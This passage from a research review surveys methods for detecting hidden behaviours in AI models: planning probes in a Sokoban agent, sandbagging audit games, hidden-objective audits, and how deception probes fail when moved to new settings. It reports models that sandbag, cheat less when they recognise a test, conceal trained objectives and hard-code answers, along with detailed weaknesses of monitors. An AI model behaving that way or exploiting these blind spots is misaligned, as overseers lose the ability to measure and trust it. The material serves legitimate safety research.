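| Board contents, nine squares | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The comparison makes it unlikely that the probes computed the agent's route themselves. The method also gave a negative result when Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores a plan as a list of moves, such as the move it will make five steps from now. Probes for these future moves did only slightly better than probes given the board, so the agent probably does not plan in that form.

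Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, these paths improved and the agent solved more puzzles. They then built puzzles in which an obvious first push would block a corridor that the agent needed later. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. An agent that searches along the corridor should need more time when the corridor is longer.

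#### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

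| Layer | Walking, trained probes | Walking, random vectors | Pushing, trained probes | Pushing, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random vectors, but the random vectors still worked surprisingly often. Their success at diverting the agent's walk varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets, so some sets must have worked quite well. Without this control, a tester could have mistaken one of these sets for part of the agent's plan. Bush and colleagues also found that interventions succeeded less often when they were too strong, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range.

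Steering could improve the agent's play as well as divert it. In another set of 200 puzzles, which had corridors the agent could block, it normally failed every one. Adding the right directions let it solve some of them without extra thinking time. General disruption of the network is unlikely to explain this improvement.

#### Erasing the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network with the same design and supplied the erasure test. They could read the network's plan without probes. Of the 96 numbers that the network keeps for each square, 59 represent the future path of the agent or a box. About half of these each represent movement in a single direction, and the rest combine two or more directions.

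Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current board, cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%. The network therefore depends on what these channels store between moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that connect the channels. Some of these weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked path and remove it, so another path can replace it. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped the agent solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The channels are active in normal play, unlike the unit that affected the output in the two-unit example,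 which was never active on ordinary inputs. The learned weights also both write to the channels and read from them. These findings are much better evidence than steering alone that the network learned to use the plan.

Neither of these experiments compares the agent with one known to play well without planning. The nearest thing to a negative case is the same agent early in training. Bush and colleagues trained new probes after every million steps for the first 50 million. At checkpoints where the probes did poorly, extra time to think helped the agent little. As probe scores rose, the extra time let it solve more additional puzzles. We would expect this if the agent was learning to plan, but the labels at each checkpoint came from the agent's behaviour at that checkpoint. If its early moves were more erratic, they would have been harder to predict from any internal state, so some of the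 rise in probe scores may reflect steadier play.

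## Behavioural tests and internal tests on the same models

The Sokoban agent's moves showed its plans being carried out, so researchers could check their probes against them. This check is not available when a model hides a behaviour or rarely shows it. To compare methods for detecting such behaviours, researchers plant behaviours in models and ask investigators to find them from outputs, activations or both.

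### What a clean record allows

When a behavioural evaluation turns up nothing, the tester can only put a limit on how common the behaviour is. Suppose the model shows the behaviour on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without the behaviour, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that answers a million similar requests a day would show the behaviour 3,000 times a day.

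The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and 1,000 rewordings of ten scenarios may give little more evidence than ten trials. It also covers only inputs like those in the test. A trigger that appears once in a million ordinary inputs will almost certainly be missing from 1,000 of them, and a tester would need about three million for a 95% chance of including it. The bound would still be correct, because the behaviour is rare on ordinary inputs, but someone who knows the trigger can produce the behaviour every time.

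The same arithmetic applies to detectors. The Microsoft scanner for poisoned models flagged none of 13 clean ones, but solving the equation for n = 13 shows that its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

### Models that recognise tests

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

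A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

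*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that found a change in the more worrying direction. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

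Internal measurements can help show how far to trust a behavioural test. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the internal evidence linked awareness of the test to the model's decisions. The evidence supported such a link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

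Steering could help provide that estimate. If a tester weakens the model's internal signs of recognising a test and its behaviour stays the same, the original result becomes more credible. Apollo Research gives this kind of test as one reason outside evaluators need access to models' internals. Another reason is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### Elicitation and password-locked models

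A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose to conceal what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it, and testers use elicitation to find out which.

A tester who fine-tunes the model on correct demonstrations doesn't have to search for a prompt that elicits the behaviour. However, the tester must be able to train the model and needs someone who can supply correct answers.

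To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need models that they can prove have a hidden ability. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are suitable because supplying the password reveals the ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models as stand-ins for models that sandbag. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, and the password could not contain any help with the task.

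### A blind search for sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues split into two teams. The red team trained five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning, coding, difficult science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They did not know how the red team had trained the models, but could compare each one with a small Llama model they knew was benign.

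In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They did not learn the results of the first phase until the end. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests by imitating the small Llama model | 25% | 96% |
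| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the small Llama model, with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Maple and Oak both ended with a score of 49%, which was correct only for Maple. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% on every sandbagging model to win.

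Tossing a coin for each model would have produced at most one correct answer 19% of the time. The first result is therefore only weak evidence that the methods are worse than guessing, and it gives no reason to rely on them. The methods failed in different ways.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | No signal | Some suspicion | Frequent false alarms |
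| Prompting | Little improvement | 8-point improvement on the hacking puzzles | Often as much improvement as Cedar or more |
| Deception probes | Strong signal on many tests | No usable signal | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one demonstration | Full performance | Full performance, but only tried after the game | Sometimes improved |

#### Transcripts and prompts

The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and declared it the only model fit to deploy. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. Two benign models, Baobab and Yew, looked more suspicious. An AI assistant that reviewed Baobab's transcripts took the model's 49.9% accuracy as a sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to 50%. The team suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed. They expected Yew to be more capable than the small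 Llama model, but it was the same model with padding.

Prompting misled the testers more than anything else. They tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting only a sandbagging model to improve much. But benign models improved too, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. Each model responded to different prompts, so the small Llama model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

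These methods had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms on three benign ones. One of the simpler models had learned to sandbag from explicit instructions to do badly, and sometimes made obviously deliberate errors.

#### Probes

The blue team trained its probes on activations recorded while a model made true or false statements in the role of an honest or a dishonest character. The probes scored higher on Cedar than on the benign reference model across many tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's scores were also higher than those of the model it came from, and fell when they supplied the password. The difference remained when they compared only questions with the same outcome, so wrong answers alone did not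 explain it. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered on purpose.

The blue team saw the main signal during the game but did not act on it, because they had no password to compare against and weren't sure that the probes measured deception. They could still check the probes by instructing each model to sandbag and seeing whether the probe scores rose as its test scores fell. Oak's probes failed this check, so the team was right to ignore them. Later analysis confirmed that Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

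Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. The blue team noticed this but couldn't reliably correct for it. The false alarm on Maple came from the baseline. To compare models, the team measured how far each model's scores rose above its own scores on a small set of ordinary conversations. Maple's scores rose noticeably, but the effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set. A good baseline has to resemble the tests closely but contain no sandbagging, which is hard to guarantee in an untrusted model.

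Models can also be trained to mislead a particular detector. The rules barred the red team from doing this to detectors that read activations, so the probes might do worse against an opponent who does.

Two other internal methods, which Taylor and colleagues tried only after the game, were no more decisive. One adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt whatever holds its performance back. On average, the best noisy version scored 1.09 times as high as the original on tests where the model was sandbagging and 1.04 times as high on tests where it performed well, but the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. The other method used sparse autoencoders, which found features for programming errors and hedging in the sandbagging models. Those features could be a clue. But in the unmodified Llama model that Cedar and Oak came from, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing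 unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. A tester could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

#### Training on one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took a single correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it many times and kept the version that improved most on the test. This training always raised Cedar's performance above what it reached with its password, and Cedar improved most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most. The team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

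They ran out of time before they could do the same with the hacking puzzles, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging. Training Oak on two other tasks did not raise its hacking score, so they wrongly became less confident that it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues completed the experiment afterwards, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the gain from the demonstration was much larger than the ability Oak had been hiding.

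Gains by benign models were a problem here too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small Llama model gained 10 on some of the reasoning questions. Keeping the best version of each model would also have inflated the improvements, since some versions score higher by luck. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win or draw by copying the demonstrated moves. These models had learned the winning or drawing moves from the test itself, which is the risk of training a model, even a little, before judging what it can do.

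Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Evaluators need to know whether an improvement came from hidden ability or new learning if they want to find out whether a model was sandbagging, but not if they only want to measure how well it can perform. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, and that five models in each round and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates.

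### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors searching for hidden objectives, unlike the blue team in the sandbagging game, do not know what kind of behaviour to look for. In an audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), four teams examined a language model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Unlike Taylor and colleagues, the organisers did not include benign models designed to provoke false alarms.

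People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything Anthropic researchers do.

The models also differ in how they learned the behaviour. Half were trained on conversations that demonstrated it, and half on documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to confess to it. Half learned this only from examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other half also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, which made them harder to audit.

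Every version of the agent, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and set its system prompt, and most versions had one more tool. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made 10 guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each figure below is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
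| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that begins with chosen words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

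The three best tools need only the tested model's outputs. They did best because a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. In two thirds of the runs where agents had the raw-text tool without the helper model, they never used the tool.

#### Did internal tools help?

Five of the tools used activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. How useful they were depended on how the model had been trained.

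| Models | Average effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents, weaker training against confessing | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Trained on conversations, weaker training against confessing | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Trained on documents, stronger training against confessing | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Trained on conversations, stronger training against confessing | Success fell by 3.8 points |

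These effects roughly cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the poor result. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. By these figures, the other four tools together improved the success rate by about three percentage points on average.

The output-based methods also lost most of their advantage on the models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on those models.

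One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Looking inside the models helped the agent find this behaviour. For the version trained on documents with the weaker protection, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the right questions. But with two of the output-based tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

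None of the internal tools helped with the models that praised Anthropic researchers. A likely reason is that the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from 50 general prompts, and probably none of those came from someone who claimed to work at Anthropic. Like a behavioural test, an internal tool can miss a conditional behaviour if no prompt meets the condition. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

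The agent sometimes failed to use evidence that its tools had found. One set of models faked success on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a detector can do well when researchers test it alone and still add nothing to an investigation. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might close some of the gap.

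The comparison also left out one of the more promising internal methods, because none of its five tools compared a model with an earlier copy of itself. The Activation Difference Lens does this, and the agent using it clearly outperformed agents that could only chat.

### Cost and kinds of error

The sandbagging game used 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model, not counting the blue team's preparation time. Most of the work in using a probe is checking what it measures. The blue team did not have time to establish this for its probes, so it made no use of a correct signal. Training on a demonstration needs a separate run for every model and every test, so the team never reached the run that would have exposed Oak. AuditBench's agents are much cheaper to run and can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, but someone first has to build the tools and filter their output so that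 an agent can use it.

The two projects also measured different errors. Taylor and colleagues counted false alarms, which made up three of the blue team's four mistakes in the first phase. AuditBench has no benign models, and an agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Its success rates measure how often a tool leads an agent to the hidden behaviour when one exists. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether one exists, and would have to investigate all 10 guesses. Running the same agents on models without a planted behaviour would show how often they still make a convincing case for one.

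## How far a detector carries over to new cases

A detector that finds planted behaviours in an experiment is useful only if it also works on behaviours that nobody planted. The cases researchers apply a detector to can differ from the examples they used to build it in four ways: the inputs may come from a new setting, the inputs may lack the words that revealed the behaviour, the model may be different, or the model may have acquired the behaviour in a different way. A detector can still work after one of these changes and fail after another, so each needs its own test.

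### Deception probes in new settings

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one training set, instructions told the model to be honest or deceptive, and in the other, the model played a character with an incentive to lie. The paper then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model either concealed its use of inside information while acting as a trader or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

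The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still consider this insufficient as a robust defence.

The 1% false alarm rate comes from chats unrelated to deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short summary of the work, notes that the probe fired far less on these chats, so it may partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text. It also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. The rate is therefore probably higher in conversations where deception comes up.

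The summary also compares the probes with GPT-4o, which read each transcript and judged whether the model had been deceptive. The best probes did about as well as GPT-4o, so in these settings the deception was often visible in the text. A probe built from a single question, as the defection probes for sleeper agents were, worked poorly.

A detector's high average score can hide a failure on the cases that matter most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a lie detector on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies were responses to instructions, and on those the AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. On lies that the models told without instruction, it was only 0.53 to 0.72. These made up 9% of the deceptive responses from the smaller model and 4% from the larger one, too few to lower the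 overall score much.

### Why a probe can fail when the information is there

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the cause of such failures in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on 231 role-play responses and tested it in three of the settings from the earlier work. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to say whether it had used inside information, 0.706 when it wrote a report on its trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

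They then reduced the activations to the 100 principal components along which the role-play responses varied most, and trained new probes on labelled examples from each new setting. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950. Those 100 components therefore contained the information in a form that a linear probe could use, and the role-play probe did badly because its direction was wrong for the new settings.

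For example, suppose one component is +1 for deceptive responses and −1 for honest ones in every setting. A second component responds to the word "No" and has the same values as the first in the role-play data. A probe that adds the first component to twice the second scores every deceptive response 3 and every honest one −3 in that data. In a new setting, "No" appears in half of the deceptive responses and half of the honest ones. Deceptive responses then score 3 or −1, honest ones score 1 or −3, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. Removing the second component would restore the AUROC to 1, even with the weight on the first unchanged.

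Yoo and Skapars searched for the components to keep by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new setting. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

| Components the role-play probe could use | Labels needed from the new setting | Report on trades | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
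| 19 components chosen from descriptions | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen by the search | Yes, to choose the components | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The search results come from held-out examples, but the components were chosen using other labelled examples from the same setting. The results therefore show that a good set of components exists, but not that a tester could find it for a setting without labels. A tester who had labels could train a new probe instead.

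To choose components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play responses with the highest and lowest values on each component. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that it rated 6, the highest rating it gave, in two separate runs. One contrasted denying or deflecting with giving specific details.

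On the trading reports, this closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. The descriptions missed some useful components. For both settings, the search chose the same component, which the language model had rated 3 because it seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates. Simpler rules also failed. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse than the search in both settings, and choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the original probe.

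*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) explains this more broadly by proposing that models have some truth-related directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. A probe could then transfer well or badly depending on which kind it uses, and even a broadly trained probe could miss a new type of deception.

Detectors may carry over better to new cases with larger models and more training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports on probes trained to detect falsehoods on up to 152,980 examples, then tested on AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The probes' performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data, but it was far lower on the smallest model in each family.

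### Longer inputs and other formats

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Google used the findings when it deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. These probes detect a property of the user's request, not a behaviour the model has learned, but they show what happens to a probe when real inputs differ from its training data.

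Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but the tests included prompts padded with code, some to nearly the maximum length of about a million tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
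| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages scores across all tokens in the prompt. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens, the average is 4.5. With 900,000, it is about −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this was not enough to stop the harmless tokens from diluting the attack's score.

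The selected probe instead computes a weighted average for every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. A run inside the attack scores 10 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high maximum by accident. One probe that used the maximum over single tokens caught all of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts.

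Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changes in style were harder to handle than changes in length. The selected probe missed 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them.

### When true cases are rare

When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on unrelated harmless prompts 10 times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

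Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of responses that are deceptive. Raising d to 100% would barely change the result, but lowering f to 0.1% would make nearly half the alarms real.

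A second check can also help. If a second detector had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, both would raise about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 90% of their shared alarms would be real. But two probes trained on the same data would probably share many mistakes. Kramár and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check only the prompts their probe was uncertain about, which were about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone.

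### Without the telltale words

The text a model reads or writes sometimes states its behaviour outright. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to sandbag, or the model may write in its reasoning that it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested how much probes depend on such text when detecting sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

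The researchers also trained model organisms that never mention the behaviour in their outputs. The probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, little better than guessing, compared with 0.89. In the sandbagging game, however, the deception probes gave a strong signal on Cedar even though its transcripts looked innocent.

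When a model has written out its intentions, a person or another language model can read them too, so these cases do not show that the probe detects anything beyond the text. A monitor may still reasonably use what the model wrote.

Probes that classify prompts can have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after researchers removed the most predictive words. The probes then usually ranked malicious prompts below harmless ones, perhaps because they associated the remaining words with harmless prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test mostly responded to the structured format of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

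However, a probe can detect more than vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

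### From one model to another

A probe's weights refer to particular units, which usually play different roles in separately trained models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B, and vice versa. The two models have the same number of layers and units per layer, but the probes did no better than chance.

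To make probes portable, they described each input by its relation to a fixed set of 300 or 600 examples, called anchors. For each model, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector g and computed the angle between the input's vector and each anchor's:

angle = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

Both models process the same anchors, so a probe trained on the angles from the first model can use the angles from the new one. The probe needs no labelled examples from the new model.

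One measure of how well a probe carries over to other models is the share of its advantage over chance that it keeps. For example, a probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an average AUROC of 0.818 on the model it was trained on and 0.780 on others. Chance is 0.5, so the probe kept 0.280/0.318, or 88%, of its advantage. The share was 85% for detecting unsafe answers, 91% for predicting the correct option in a quiz and 99% for predicting the option the model would choose.

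Some transfers failed completely despite these averages. On the maths task, transferred probes scored about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79. As with the role-play probe, the information was available but the transferred decision rule did not fit the new model. A low score from a transferred probe is therefore weak evidence that the new model lacks the information.

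#### Properties of the input and behaviours of the model

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that how well a probe transfers between models depends strongly on whether it detects a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, or of the model's behaviour, such as whether it gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. They used 600 unlabelled sentences to find the rotation that best aligned one model's activations with another's, then rotated the probe's direction to match. Across six models, probes for several properties of the input kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance.

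For sycophancy, the label recorded whether the model being tested changed its own answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of logistic regression probes fell from 0.82 on their own model to 0.62 on others, and that of difference-of-means probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is partly because the models often gave in on different prompts, with an agreement of 0.26 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Over all prompts, Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the difference-of-means probes' drop to these differences in behaviour and 69% to the direction transferring poorly.

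The maths probes also predict something about the model's own performance, and they transferred better. But some problems are hard for most models, so a probe could predict performance fairly well by detecting how hard a problem is.

Difference-of-means probes generally transferred to other models at least as well as logistic regression, although they can be less accurate within one model. Logistic regression gives large weights to directions with little noise, and those directions may be different in another model.

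A detector can also seem to transfer between models because of a superficial difference between prompts. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe based on 48 anchors transferred across model families. However, the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, and the results became mixed when the researchers made the prompts equal in length.

#### Successors of the same model

Probes transfer more easily between a model and models derived from it. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied the probes unchanged to chatbots and reasoning models built from those base models. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on the original set of prompts and 0.053 on a second set. Tsatsos also cites Anthropic's finding that directions for detecting sleeper agents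 worked across different hidden goals when the base model was the same, but not across base models.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested more kinds of probe and found more failures. Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most about 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least this much in 57% of tests for probes that detected private information, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. The more stable probes used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree.

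Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the information rather than destroyed it. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 affected cases.

In all these experiments, the probe distinguishes between inputs to a model. None of them tests whether a detector could tell which new models have learned a behaviour.

### Behaviours acquired by another route

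Two models can learn the same behaviour in different ways. The clearest evidence that this affects detection is still Szablewski and colleagues' work on equally strong quirks. Among their student models, the activation oracle's success also depended on how the teacher had acquired the quirk. It averaged 28.9% when the teacher had learned from demonstrations, 21.7% from documents and 5.6% from pairs of better and worse answers.

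Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain such differences, because changing the order of the training data had little effect on the one quirk tested. Generating the data with a different method, however, made the submarine quirk harder to detect with every tool tried. These tools describe a model's behaviour in words or tokens, so the results don't show how well a trained probe would carry over.

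Research on emergent misalignment is relevant to whether a detector carries over to models trained on different data. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, to misbehave in unrelated conversations too. Earlier work found that different training data produced very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found high similarities among the directions from models trained on conversations, but low and sometimes negative similarities between those directions and the ones from models trained on insecure code. Removing a bad-advice model's own misalignment direction made it misbehave less, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version of the same model made the bad-advice model misbehave more.

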